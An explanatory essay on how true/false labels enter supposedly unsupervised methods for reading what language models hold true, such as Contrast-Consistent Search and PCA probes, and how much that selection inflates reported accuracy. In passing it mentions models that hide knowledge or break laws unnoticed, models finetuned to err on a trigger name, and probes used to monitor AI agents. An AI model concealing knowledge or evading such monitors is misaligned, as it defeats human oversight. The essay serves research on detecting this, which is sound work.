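# Hidden supervision in unsupervised methods for finding what language models hold true

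## How truth is sought without labels, and where labels can enter

Unsupervised truth-finding techniques aim to identify which statements a language model internally treats as true, without using examples labeled true or false. The best known is Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*.

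A method is called unsupervised when its training step uses no labels. But the researchers who build and test it have true/false labels for their test questions, and they make many other decisions, such as which questions to include, how to word them, which part of the network to read, and which of several runs to keep. If labels guide any of these decisions, the method is indirectly supervised, and its reported accuracy may be higher than anyone could get on questions whose answers nobody knows. How much higher is an empirical question, and researchers disagree about whether this is a concern.

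### Activations, layers and probes

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the network computes a vector, a long list of numbers called activations, and revises it in a series of steps called layers. DeepMind's Chinchilla-70B, for instance, has 80 layers. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) informally describes the vector as a "summary of the text so far", which is why researchers usually read it at the last token, where the sentence is complete.

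A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a model's activations without changing the model. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the linear version to study what a network's middle layers contribute. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the sum measures how far along that direction a text lies. If true statements fall towards one end and false statements towards the other, the probe can tell them apart.

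Finding such a direction is routine with labels. Researchers fit a logistic regression to a few hundred statements that someone has marked true or false. The resulting probe's accuracy is the supervised ceiling, and researchers compare label-free methods against it on the same data.

### Why anyone would do without labels

The problem is questions whose answers nobody can check. Burns and colleagues argue that a model trained to imitate human text may reproduce human errors, and that a model trained to please human raters may output errors the raters cannot detect. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, raise the same concern about current training practice and expect human supervision to grow less reliable as tasks get harder. EleutherAI, an AI research group, connects CCS to the broader problem of extracting the information a highly capable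 system must contain, even when the system has an incentive to conceal it. Christiano and colleagues named this problem Eliciting Latent Knowledge in 2021.

A supervised probe is a poor tool for finding what a model holds true, because if people mislabel the hard questions, a probe trained on their labels may learn to predict what people believe. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) notes that label-free probes have an advantage even on easy questions, because they do not assume that the model's verdicts agree with those of human annotators.

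Some evidence suggests that activations can stay informative when a model's output goes wrong. Burns and colleagues put a string of absurdly wrong answers in front of each question, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. The accuracy of UnifiedQA's direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This evidence is limited, because only UnifiedQA showed a large drop. A prefix of correct answers also had a similar effect, so the strange format may have caused the drop rather than the falsehoods.

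The motive also constrains how researchers should test these methods. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, score every method with the true labels of held-out questions, and they acknowledge that nobody would have such labels for tasks beyond human ability. Everyone in this field does something similar, since there is no other way to measure accuracy. They use success on questions people can answer as a proxy for success on questions people can't, which works only if the method would have run the same way without the answers.

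### Contrast-Consistent Search on one question

Take "Are cats mammals?", an example from Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. CCS begins by writing the question out twice, once with each answer:

- $x^+$: "Are cats mammals? Yes"
- $x^-$: "Are cats mammals? No"

A contrast pair consists of two texts, one true and one false. The method relies on this fact but doesn't use a label for which text is true. The researcher runs both texts through the model and records an activation vector for each, $\phi(x^+)$ and $\phi(x^-)$.

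The two vectors differ for a boring reason as well as an interesting one: one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To get rid of the boring difference, the researcher averages the vectors of all the "Yes" texts in the dataset, does the same for all the "No" texts, and subtracts each group's mean from its members. With $i$ numbering the questions,

$$\tilde{\phi}(x_i^+) = \phi(x_i^+) - \mu^+, \qquad \tilde{\phi}(x_i^-) = \phi(x_i^-) - \mu^-.$$

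What remains for the cat question is the way its "Yes" version departs from a typical "Yes" version, and likewise for "No". (Burns and colleagues also rescale the vectors, but say this matters less.)

A linear probe then turns each vector into a number between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that the text is true:

$$p(x) = \sigma(\theta^\top \tilde{\phi}(x) + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

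Here $\theta$ is the direction and $b$ an offset. The direction starts out random, and training adjusts both to make a loss as small as possible. The loss has two parts:

$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \left[p(x_i^+) - (1 - p(x_i^-))\right]^2$$

$$L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\{p(x_i^+),\, p(x_i^-)\}^2$$

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its denial. Giving every statement a probability of 0.5 meets this condition but is useless, so CCS adds a confidence loss that penalizes this solution. The unsupervised loss is the sum of the two losses, averaged over all questions.

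Suppose the probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No". The consistency loss is $(0.9 - 0.8)^2 = 0.01$, the confidence loss is $0.2^2 = 0.04$, and the total is 0.05. A probe that gave 0.5 to both would have a consistency loss of zero but a confidence loss of 0.25, so its total would be five times that of the first probe.

To answer the question after training, CCS averages the two estimates of "Yes":

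$$\tilde{p}(q_i) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(p(x_i^+) + (1 - p(x_i^-))\right).$$

With 0.9 and 0.2, this comes to 0.85, which is above 0.5, so the answer is "Yes". Outputs of 0.2 and 0.9 would give the same loss but the opposite answer, because the loss does not determine which end of the direction means "true" (the sign ambiguity).

The consistency idea gives CCS its name and most of its appeal, but the confidence part of the loss may contribute more to its accuracy. Schouten and Bloem retrained CCS on Meta's Llama-2-7b with either part of the loss removed, using datasets on which the full method already did well. On Amazon product reviews, the full loss gave 93% accuracy, the confidence part alone gave 94%, and the consistency part alone gave 67%. On simple statements about cities, the figures were 99%, 98% and 70%. Ruling out the answer-0.5 solution by other means did not fix the consistency-only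 probes. They argue that confident outputs require vectors that project far from zero, which favours directions along which the activations vary a lot. So CCS is in good part a search for a direction of high variance.

### The PCA probe

There is a much shorter way to find a direction of high variance. Principal component analysis (PCA) is a standard statistical method that finds the direction along which a cloud of points spreads out most. Burns and colleagues apply it to the differences within contrast pairs. For each question, compute

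$$c_i = \tilde{\phi}(x_i^+) - \tilde{\phi}(x_i^-),$$

find the unit vector $v$ that maximises $\sum_i (v^\top c_i)^2$, and sort the questions by whether $v^\top c_i$ is above or below zero. If truth is the main thing that still differs between the halves of a pair, the questions with the answer "Yes" gather on one side and those with the answer "No" on the other. The procedure needs no random start and no learning rate.

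Vicidomini proves that, in a close relative of the PCA probe, a step of this kind finds the same direction, up to sign, however the statements in each pair are labeled. Let $h_i^A$ and $h_i^B$ be the activations of the two statements in pair $i$, and write their difference as $d_i = s_i(h_i^A - h_i^B)$, where $s_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$ depending on which statement is labeled true. The dominant direction depends only on the sum $\sum_i d_i d_i^\top$. Each term contains $s_i$ twice, and $s_i^2 = 1$, so the labels cancel.

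The step does use the knowledge that the two statements differ in truth value. For a clear-cut question followed by "Yes" and "No", that knowledge follows from the grammar. But writing a pair like Vicidomini's "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet" requires some knowledge of astronomy.

### The original results

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten datasets covering sentiment, news topics, textual inference, story endings, reading comprehension and common sense. They took 1,000 examples from each dataset except one, which had only 500. They trained on 60% of the examples and tested on the other 40%. Each dataset had 8 to 13 prompts (wordings of the question), nine on average.

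Their baseline was zero-shot prompting, which gives the model the question with no worked examples and takes whichever answer has the higher probability. Because models often favour one answer regardless of the question, they also ran a calibrated version, which shifts the threshold until the predictions are split evenly between the two answers. The ceiling was logistic regression trained on the labelled training split. All figures are percentages of correct answers, averaged over prompts and datasets.

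| Method | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | GPT-J | T5 | UnifiedQA | T0 | Mean without T0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 60.1 | 68.6 | 53.2 | 55.4 | 76.8 | 87.9 | 62.8 |
| Calibrated zero-shot | 64.3 | 76.3 | 56.0 | 58.8 | 80.4 | 90.5 | 67.2 |
| PCA probe | 65.7 | 77.0 | 60.8 | 68.3 | 78.8 | 65.3 | 70.1 |
| CCS | 62.1 | 78.5 | 61.7 | 71.5 | 82.1 | 77.6 | 71.2 |
| Supervised ceiling | 79.8 | 86.1 | 78.1 | 84.6 | 89.8 | 90.5 | 83.7 |

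The means leave out T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets.

CCS beats calibrated prompting by 4.0 points on average. Burns and colleagues put the standard error of such an average at no more than about 0.8 points, so chance in the sampling of questions does not explain the gap. But the gap varies widely by model, from a 12.7-point win for CCS on T5 to a 2.2-point loss on RoBERTa, and CCS's average advantage across the four models other than T5 is a little under 2 points. CCS achieves about 63% of the supervised ceiling's improvement over chance accuracy (50%), and calibrated prompting achieves about 51%. The accuracy of CCS also varies less across prompts, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points against 6.1 for calibrated prompting.

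The PCA probe scores within about a point of CCS. Farquhar and colleagues take this as a sign that contrast pairs and ordinary unsupervised learning account for much of CCS's performance. Their interpretation fits what Schouten and Bloem later found about the loss.

These models are old by now, but the methods are still used. In 2025, Laurito, Belrose and colleagues published *CCS-Lib*, a software package for running CCS, and in 2026 Canavan and colleagues tested both CCS and the PCA probe. Newer approaches include Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), by Wen and colleagues, which searches for a set of labels that are logically consistent and that a model can predict from one another.

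### Training, selection and scoring

Researchers can use true labels in three ways in an experiment like this. Training labels go into the loss, as they do for the supervised ceiling, but CCS uses none. Scoring labels are used only to count how many answers a finished method got right. Selection labels help a researcher choose among layers, prompts, settings, runs or signs.

One way to tell whether labels were used for selection or only for scoring is to imagine deleting them. If they were used only for scoring, the method would return the same answers, but nobody would know how accurate they were. If they were used for selection, the method might return different answers, or the researcher might have no rule for choosing which answers to return.

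Hidden supervision is any use of true labels outside the training loss that affects which result a researcher reports or how people interpret it. Selection labels are its most common form. Its most extreme form is best-case selection, in which the researcher tries every option on the labelled test data and reports the highest score. The opposite is a label-free protocol, in which the researcher fixes every choice, including the sign, before anyone looks at a label from the target task.

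Few-shot learning, in which a language model does a task from a handful of examples, has had a similar problem with hidden labels. Researchers once took its results as proof of how little data models needed. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) objected that many of those researchers had chosen their prompts and settings using large labelled validation sets. They called this "tuned" few-shot learning, and reserved "true" few-shot learning for work that makes these choices using only the few given examples. On a test of factual recall, prompts chosen the "true" way scored 5 to 7 points below the best prompts chosen with held-out labels. The setting differs from that of CCS and the number does not carry over, but an effect of that size would matter a great deal, because the whole advantage of CCS over calibrated prompting is 4 points.

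### One pass through the pipeline

Labels can first enter through the data. Burns and colleagues balanced every dataset so that both answers occur equally often, which requires knowing the answers. Balance also suits the calibrated baseline, since its threshold assumes an even split. For the news-topic questions, they paired an article's correct topic with a randomly chosen wrong one, so they needed the label to write the question. Similarly, Canavan and colleagues kept exactly one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

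Labels can also enter through the choice of prompt. Burns and colleagues mostly avoided this choice by averaging over all their wordings. But in a side experiment on how few examples CCS can train on, they used only the wording with the highest zero-shot accuracy for each model and dataset, and computing accuracy requires labels.

The next choice is which layer and token to read. Burns and colleagues fixed the last layer and the last token in advance. For their three models with an encoder, which reads the input, and a decoder, which writes the output, they used whichever half generally gave the lower unsupervised loss. Neither rule needs labels. Canavan and colleagues instead used the layer where CCS performed best on the plain version of GSM8K. That choice relied on GSM8K labels, which are clearly selection labels for their GSM8K experiments but come from another task for their experiments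 on political statements and news comments.

Vicidomini, which has a section on "where labels enter", counts two points at which they enter the pipeline once the pairs exist, the sign and the final scoring. It leaves out a third, the choice of peak layer, which it bases on the accuracy of the ranking on labelled training folds. It does rerun the whole procedure with scrambled labels to measure how much the scan over layers can gain by luck.

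Settings are the numbers that govern training, such as the learning rate, which controls how far the probe moves at each step. Burns and colleagues used 0.01, which they say worked well for consistently reaching a low unsupervised loss, so by their account they chose it without labels. Perez and colleagues doubt such accounts in few-shot learning, where they think it unlikely that anyone designed its sophisticated algorithms without looking at validation results.

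The choice of run matters because CCS starts from a random direction, and different starts can produce different probes. Schouten and Bloem trained 30 probes to read the answer token on SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. Their mean accuracy was 71%, with a standard deviation of 14 points, so using labels to pick the best run would give a much higher accuracy than the mean. Burns and colleagues instead trained ten times and kept the run with the lowest unsupervised loss.

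Labels can enter through the choice of when to stop training, which is easy to overlook. Burns and colleagues ended every run after 1,000 passes through the data. A researcher who instead stopped when accuracy on labelled questions peaked would be using selection labels. Perez and colleagues cite few-shot studies in which researchers chose the stopping point by validation performance.

Labels can enter last in the choice of sign, which determines which end of the probe's output counts as true. Burns and colleagues scored the test set under both readings and kept the higher accuracy, which Farquhar and colleagues call "truth-disambiguation". Canavan and colleagues chose the sign that gives the higher AUROC, which is the chance that a random true item scores above a random false one. For a typical dataset of Burns and colleagues, choosing the sign uses 400 test labels to decide between two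 options.

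## The case that a few selection labels do little harm

There is a serious case that most selection labels in this field do little harm, including the 400 test labels used to choose between two signs. Burns and colleagues hint at part of this case in their paper.

### Labels that only name the two groups

Burns and colleagues say they used the test labels to choose the sign "for simplicity in our evaluations". In an appendix, they describe how conjunctions of statements could in principle determine the sign without labels, but they report no test of this.

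The best available argument that a few labels do little harm is that CCS splits the questions without them, and it is surprising that this split lines up with the truth at all. On this view, naming the two groups afterwards is a minor step, since someone who knew the answers to a few easy questions could do it in a minute. People who study clustering algorithms similarly match the clusters to known classes before they count errors, and they still call the algorithms unsupervised.

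This defence would be worth less if Burns and colleagues had used labels all over the place. For the most part they didn't.

| Choice | Their rule | What the rule relied on |
|---|---|---|
| Layer and token | Last layer and last token by default | Nothing |
| Encoder or decoder | The half with the generally lower unsupervised loss | Unsupervised loss |
| Run | The lowest loss out of ten | Unsupervised loss |
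| Learning rate | 0.01, which reached a low loss consistently | Unsupervised loss |
| Length of training | 1,000 passes | Nothing |
| Wording, main results | The average over all wordings | Nothing |
| Wording, small-training-set experiment | The highest zero-shot accuracy | Labels |
| Mix of answers | Equal numbers of each | Labels |
| Sign | The higher test accuracy | Test labels |

Always using the last layer lowered the CCS paper's accuracy on T5 and UnifiedQA, where CCS does better with activations from the middle of the network. A researcher using labels to choose the layer would have picked a middle one. The paper's headline accuracy of 71.2% also isn't the highest it found. That figure comes from probes trained on each dataset's own questions, while training on all ten datasets at once gave 71.5%, and training on Amazon reviews alone gave an average of 71.8% across datasets. These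 differences are too small to mean much, but a researcher selecting for the best score would have reported the 71.8%.

Labels could also have influenced the choice of CCS as the main method. Besides the PCA probe, the CCS paper tested a method that searches for a direction along which the questions form two tight clusters. That method averaged 70.2%. If CCS became the main method because it scored better than these two, which the paper doesn't state, the choice added about one point.

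Of the exceptions in the table, the choice of wording matters little because it affects only one experiment, and even there the probes were tested on every wording. The equal mix of answers matters more because it affects every result in the paper.

### Counting the information

The strongest available defence, which does not come from the CCS paper, is that selection labels carry very little information. The answer to a yes-or-no question carries one bit if both answers are equally likely, and a choice among $K$ options conveys at most $\log_2 K$ bits. Choosing a sign therefore conveys at most one bit. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models that Canavan and colleagues use, has 32 layers, so choosing a layer conveys at most five bits. Suppose an unscrupulous researcher tries both signs, all 32 layers, nine wordings and ten runs, and reports the best combination. Choosing among these 5,760 combinations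 conveys at most about 12.5 bits. By comparison, the supervised probe on a typical dataset of Burns and colleagues trains on 600 labels, which carry up to 600 bits.

Selecting with only a few bits of label information limits overfitting, where a method scores better on the labels used to choose it than it would on fresh questions. With 32 layers and two signs there are 64 options, and each is in effect a completed answer sheet for the 400 test questions, fixed before anyone looks at the answer key. If the key were random, so that there was nothing to find, a given sheet would have roughly a 1 in 25,000 chance of getting 60% or more right. The chance that any of the 64 would do so is therefore at most about 1 in 400.

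A supervised probe can overfit much more. Its weights usually outnumber its 600 training examples. When they do, it can fit almost any set of labels, including a random one, so its accuracy on those examples provides almost no information.

The general rule follows from a standard inequality (Hoeffding's). If a researcher picks the best of $K$ fixed options using $n$ independent labelled questions, the winner's measured accuracy exceeds its true accuracy, on average, by at most

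$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln K}{2n}}.$$

The table gives this ceiling for a researcher who chooses separately for each dataset, with 400 test questions, and for one who chooses once for all ten of Burns and colleagues' datasets, with 3,800 test questions in total.

| What the researcher chooses | Options | Bits | Ceiling with 400 questions | Ceiling with 3,800 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 2 | 1 | 2.9 points | 1.0 point |
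| Layer | 32 | 5 | 6.6 points | 2.1 points |
| Sign and layer | 64 | 6 | 7.2 points | 2.3 points |
| Sign, layer, wording and run | 5,760 | 12.5 | 10.4 points | 3.4 points |

Real inflation should usually be well below these ceilings. Neighbouring layers tend to give similar answers, so 32 layers behave like a smaller number of distinct options, and luck matters less when one option is clearly the best. Still, a ceiling of 6.6 points is too large to ignore when the advantage is 4. A researcher can easily remove the inflation by choosing the layer with one set of labelled questions and measuring its accuracy with another.

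Even so, using labels to guide the choice may have raised the true accuracy a great deal. The number of bits limits only how far the measured accuracy can stray from the true one.

Suppose a model has 32 layers whose true accuracies are spread evenly from 55% to 85%. Labels identify the 85% layer, and its accuracy holds up on fresh questions, so the result isn't overfitted. Someone without labels couldn't tell which layer was best, and choosing at random would give an expected accuracy of 70%. The labels therefore add 15 points by supplying five bits of information. With only two layers, one at 55% and one at 85%, they would add the same 15 points with one bit. The gain depends on the gap between the best option and the one a label-free rule would pick.

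The CCS paper contains a real example of this. Burns and colleagues report that CCS scored 83.8% on UnifiedQA when absurd answers were placed in front of each question. That score came from the encoder, and the decoder gave only 73.5%. This one-bit choice changes accuracy by 10 points, more than twice the average advantage of CCS over calibrated prompting. Burns and colleagues chose the encoder by unsupervised loss, so the choice used no labels. A researcher who chose it by accuracy would have got the same 83.8%, and that use of labels would have looked trivial if measured by information count.

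### Declaring the labels

Another defence is to drop the word "unsupervised" and report how many labels a method uses. Most people who want to check a model's answers to hard questions can answer some easier ones themselves and use those answers as labels. A method that needs ten labelled examples is useful to anyone who has ten, and on this view the mistake is to describe it as needing none. As a general rule for the field, this is the best case available, and some researchers already more or less follow it.

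EleutherAI built labels openly into a successor to CCS called VINC-S, where the S stands for supervision. Like the PCA probe, it looks for the unit vector $w$ that maximises a quadratic expression:

$$w^\top\left[\alpha A_{\text{conf}} + \beta A_{\text{inv}} + \gamma A_{\text{cons}} + \sigma A_{\text{sup}}\right]w.$$

The first three matrices need no labels. They reward directions along which activations vary a lot, paraphrases of a statement are close together, and a statement and its negation are far apart. The fourth is computed from a trusted set of labelled examples and rewards directions that separate the average true example from the average false one. The weights $\alpha$, $\beta$, $\gamma$ and $\sigma$ set how much each matrix counts. The training objective uses no labels when $\sigma = 0$, and the method becomes an ordinary supervised probe when the other three weights are zero.

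EleutherAI also used labels to set the sign, by AUROC on labelled examples, and to choose the layer for one set of results. They subtracted 0.5 from each layer's validation AUROC and took the earliest layer to reach 95% of the highest result. If the best layer had an AUROC of 0.90, they would take the first layer to reach 0.88. They report all of this, so a reader can see what the method needs. The gains from the extra terms turned out to be small.

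Canavan and colleagues also include trusted labels in the problem. They give a method unlabelled examples of the hard task and labelled examples of a much easier one, such as statements about which of two numbers is larger. One of their methods trains a probe on a weighted sum of the CCS loss on the hard questions and a supervised loss on the easy ones. The easy labels determine which end of the probe means "true", so it needs no sign from the target task. Only the completely unsupervised probes get the sign that maximises AUROC, so in this respect they use more information from the target task's labels than the method that openly trains on easy labels.

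*Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is a clear example of accounting for the use of labels. The researchers study probes that read a model's judgment, such as whether a proposed answer is correct, and that fail when the instruction changes. They show the model the same input under different instructions, take the differences between its activations, and find a small set of directions that account for most of the change. This step uses no true/false labels, but they fit the probe itself on labelled examples under the ordinary question "Is the proposed answer correct?"

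When Jang and colleagues change the question to "Is the proposed answer incorrect?", the probe's AUROC is 0.650. Removing the instruction-related directions from the probe raises this to 0.802, close to the 0.805 of a probe fitted with labels under the new question. They also compare their method with one that finds the directions using labels from two response formats, and the two do about equally well. Since their method doesn't score higher, they conclude that its advantage is needing fewer kinds of labels. After settling on the method, they added another model, with their predictions written down in advance, which guards against selection in a way that declaring labels alone doesn't.

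In *CCS-Lib*, Laurito and colleagues write that their version of CCS uses "learnable Platt scaling parameters" to avoid the sign ambiguity. Platt scaling normally means fitting a scale and an offset to labelled examples, and a negative scale flips the sign. Their description doesn't mention labels at this step. If it stated whether the package uses any, and how many, readers could work out how many labels the method needs.

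Counting the labels also lets us work out what they can be used for. If a probe splits the questions with 70% accuracy, ten randomly chosen labels are enough to choose the right sign about nine times in ten, with a coin flip settling ties. But the same ten labels measure the accuracy of any one layer with a standard error of about 14 points, so they are nearly useless for choosing between layers whose accuracies differ by five points. The phrase "we used a few labels" could refer to choosing a sign or choosing a layer.

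### What would have to be true

The sign is mere bookkeeping only if people can name the groups correctly on tasks where they have no labels. Success on labelled test questions must also predict success on the questions people care about, since evaluation labels don't help a user who can't run an evaluation on those questions. That prediction may not hold. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) consider using such methods to detect AI systems that break the law in ways humans would not notice, and warn that a method's inadequacy there might stay hidden until it fails catastrophically.

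The information count supports the reported accuracies only if the options have similar true accuracies, or if some label-free rule finds an option nearly as good as the best. Researchers also try prompts, datasets and versions of a loss that never reach the paper, and $K$ must include every one they dropped because of low accuracy. The formula assumes that the options existed before anyone saw the labels, so it does not apply when a researcher invents a new option after seeing the scores.

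Researchers who declare their labels are being honest about their method, but the method is useful for hard questions only if what it learns from trusted examples carries over to them. Mallen and Belrose (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, provide some evidence that this can happen. They finetuned models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, and simple probes could still recover the correct answers, even on problems harder than those in the probes' training data. However, the researchers planted these errors, and a model's natural errors may be represented differently inside the model.

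Laurito and colleagues hold that in some cases it is crucial to avoid human labels altogether, to distinguish what a model knows from its representation of what humans believe. Trusted questions are ones people already answer correctly. A probe for truth and a probe for human belief give the same answers to these questions, so researchers cannot use labels on them to tell the two probes apart, however many they have. If human belief is easier to read than truth at some layer, labels could even steer a researcher towards it. The ten-label method is therefore worth using only if its unsupervised part favours truth over human belief where the two differ, and the whole method beats a supervised probe trained on the same ten labels.

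## The case that selection is part of the method

When researchers test CCS on labelled questions, they score one probe, which reads one layer, under one prompt wording, with one sign. Someone who wants to use CCS on questions nobody can answer has to train a new probe, and the method doesn't tell them how to make any choices the researchers made using labels. If they choose differently, the published accuracy was measured on a different probe from theirs.

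*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) studies image classifiers that must handle kinds of images missing from their training data, such as cartoons when they were trained only on photographs. It argues that any algorithm without a strategy for choosing its settings "remains incomplete", because choosing settings is a learning problem at least as hard as fitting the model. On this view, it is arbitrary to count the labels in a probe's training loss as supervision but not the labels used to choose its layer, since both determine the final probe.

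Counting bits doesn't answer this objection, since a user without labels lacks even the five bits that pick one layer out of 32.

A user could copy most of Burns and colleagues' choices, so the objection applies mainly to their choice of sign, their balanced datasets, and later work in which researchers chose the layer by its accuracy.

### Why failures would stay silent

In most of machine learning, engineers find out when they have chosen bad settings. If they pick a poor layer for a spam filter, users soon complain about spam in their inboxes. But when a method answers questions that nobody can check, users can't tell which answers are wrong, so a bad choice can go unnoticed.

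Canavan and colleagues give the example of law-breaking AI systems. Suppose a company runs a probe over 10,000 records of what its AI agents did, and the probe flags nothing. The agents may have committed no crimes, or the probe may be reading a layer where some other feature, such as the length of the record, stands out more than legality. The company sees an empty list in either case.

The unsupervised loss wouldn't necessarily show that a probe was tracking something other than truth. A probe that separates left-wing from right-wing statements can give confident and opposite probabilities to the two halves of a contrast pair, which is all the loss measures. The loss also wouldn't show that a probe's sign was reversed.

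So the accuracy researchers measure beforehand is the only warning a user gets, and it's useful only if the researchers worked under the user's conditions. Canavan and colleagues partly meet this requirement. They train probes without information about which distracting features the data contain, how many of the answers are true, or whether each question has an objective answer. They also recommend testing on datasets that share the difficulties of the intended application, and they warn that real tasks could pose difficulties their benchmarks lack. Better datasets would help, but researchers would also have to choose the layer and sign without labels, which Canavan and colleagues did not do.

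### How much the luckiest option gains by chance

Using labels to select an option can mislead readers in two ways. If a researcher picks the option that scores best on the test questions, the reported score will be inflated by luck. Picking it on separate labelled questions avoids this inflation, but the choice still needed supervision.

The size of the inflation is easy to estimate. Suppose a model has 32 layers and the probe at every layer has a true accuracy of exactly 60%. A researcher scores all 32 probes on 400 questions and reports the highest accuracy. With $a$ for the true accuracy and $n$ for the number of questions, each measured accuracy scatters around 60% with a standard deviation of

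$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{400}} \approx 0.0245.$$

If the layers' errors are independent, the 32 scores behave roughly like 32 draws from a bell curve. The highest of 32 draws from a standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, is 2.07 on average. The expected excess is therefore

$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}} \times E[\max(Z_1, \dots, Z_K)] \approx 0.0245 \times 2.07 \approx 0.051,$$

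where $K$ is the number of options and each $Z$ is a standard normal draw. The researcher reports about 65% for a method that gets 60% at every layer.

Hoeffding's inequality gave an upper limit of 6.6 points for this case, while the new figure is the amount to expect when all the options are equally good. The table gives the expected amount for larger searches, again with a true accuracy of 60%. The last column assumes that a researcher makes one choice for all ten of Burns and colleagues' datasets.

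| What the researcher searches over | Options | Average highest draw | Excess with 400 questions | Excess with 3,800 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 10 | 1.54 | 3.8 points | 1.2 points |
| Layers | 32 | 2.07 | 5.1 points | 1.6 points |
| Layers and wordings | 288 | 2.87 | 7.0 points | 2.3 points |
| Layers, wordings and runs | 2,880 | 3.53 | 8.6 points | 2.8 points |

The excess is smaller for real layers because their scores are correlated. If the 400 questions happen to be easy, all the layers score higher together, so only luck specific to one layer adds to the excess from picking the highest score. If any two layers' scores have a correlation of $\rho$, the variation specific to each layer is a share $1-\rho$ of the variance, and the expected excess is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. A correlation of 0.8 reduces the excess from 5.1 points to 2.3, and a correlation of 0.95 reduces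 it to 1.1. Even 2.3 points would be more than half of CCS's average advantage over calibrated prompting.

### An honest score for a supervised choice

If the researcher uses the labels of 200 questions to choose the layer and scores it on the other 200, the score is fair, but it measures CCS plus those 200 labels.

Now suppose the layers do differ. Of the 32 layers, the 12 earliest have a true accuracy of 50%, the middle eight have 80%, and the 12 latest have 65%. Calibrated prompting, which involves no choice of layer, gets 70% on the same questions. With 200 labels, the researcher will almost certainly pick a middle layer, and that layer will score about 80% on the other 200 questions. The researcher then reports that CCS beats prompting by 10 points.

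A user without labels might take the last layer, as Burns and colleagues did by default, and get 65%, or pick a layer at random and expect 63%. Prompting would have done better in either case, so a user who relied on the paper would have picked the worse method, even though the paper contains no error and anyone with 200 labels can reproduce its result.

Collecting more labelled questions reduces the role of luck, but the gap between the best layer and the last layer stays at 15 points whatever the size of the test set. The extra labels only make the researcher more likely to find the best layer.

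A method that used 200 labels should be compared with other methods that use 200 labels. Perez and colleagues apply this rule to few-shot learning, proposing that a tuned method be compared with ordinary supervised learning on the combined training and validation examples. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2021), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, go further and argue that anyone who has labels for the target task should train on them. That goes too far when labels are very scarce, because ten labels can usually determine a probe's sign but are too few to train a good probe. With 200 labels, a supervised probe is a serious alternative, and a paper that used them to choose its CCS layer should report how such a probe performs.

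### Three fields that had the same argument

Researchers in other parts of machine learning have argued about labels used for selection, and some reran the experiments to see how much the labels mattered.

The same argument was made earlier about semi-supervised learning, in which a classifier learns from a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones. Oliver, Odena and colleagues pointed out in *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (2018) that the experiments often used far more labels for choosing settings than for training. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, researchers typically trained on 1,000 labels and kept about 7,000 more for validation, although anyone who really had 8,000 labels would train on most of them.

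Oliver and colleagues then asked how well a small validation set can distinguish between methods. By Hoeffding's inequality, it takes nearly 20,000 labelled examples to measure an error rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, and the methods often differed by about a point or less. They also scored trained models on ten separate random validation sets of each size. They could distinguish some of the methods with as many validation labels as training labels, but not with a tenth as many. Because the choice of images might affect two models' scores in similar ways, making the difference between them steadier than either score, they measured the differences too. On small validation sets, these still varied by more than the gaps between methods.

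They also gave every method, and the baseline that used no unlabelled data, the same 1,000 rounds of tuning. In an earlier paper, a method called the Π-Model had cut the error rate on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, from 34.85% to 12.36%. In the rerun it cut the error rate from 20.26% to 16.37%, so the gain shrank from 22 points to 4. The two papers used different networks, so tuning can't explain the whole change, but most of it came from a better baseline. Something similar could happen when CCS is compared with prompting. Researchers can choose the wording for prompting, but with CCS they can also choose the layer, run and sign, so picking the best of everything will inflate the probe's score more than the baseline's.

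Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran a much larger comparison, of nine algorithms on seven image datasets. Each dataset was divided into domains, such as photographs and cartoons, and in each test they hid one domain and trained on the rest. They tried 20 random settings per algorithm and chose among them by three rules. They repeated the study three times, training 45,900 networks in all. No algorithm beat plain training on the pooled data by more than a point on average under any of the rules.

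Their third rule, which they call the oracle, chooses settings by accuracy on the hidden domain. They chose settings on a fifth of the hidden domain's images and scored on the rest, so luck in the selection doesn't inflate these scores. Any gain comes from choosing with labels. The gain averaged about two points across datasets but was far larger on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose colours relate to the labels differently in each domain. The table gives accuracy in percent for plain training and for Invariant Risk Minimization (IRM), an algorithm that looks for features that predict the label in the same way in every domain.

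| How the settings were chosen | Plain training, all datasets | Plain training, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training domains | 67.0 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Leaving out one training domain at a time | 63.8 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Labels from the hidden domain (oracle) | 68.9 | 58.5 | 70.2 |

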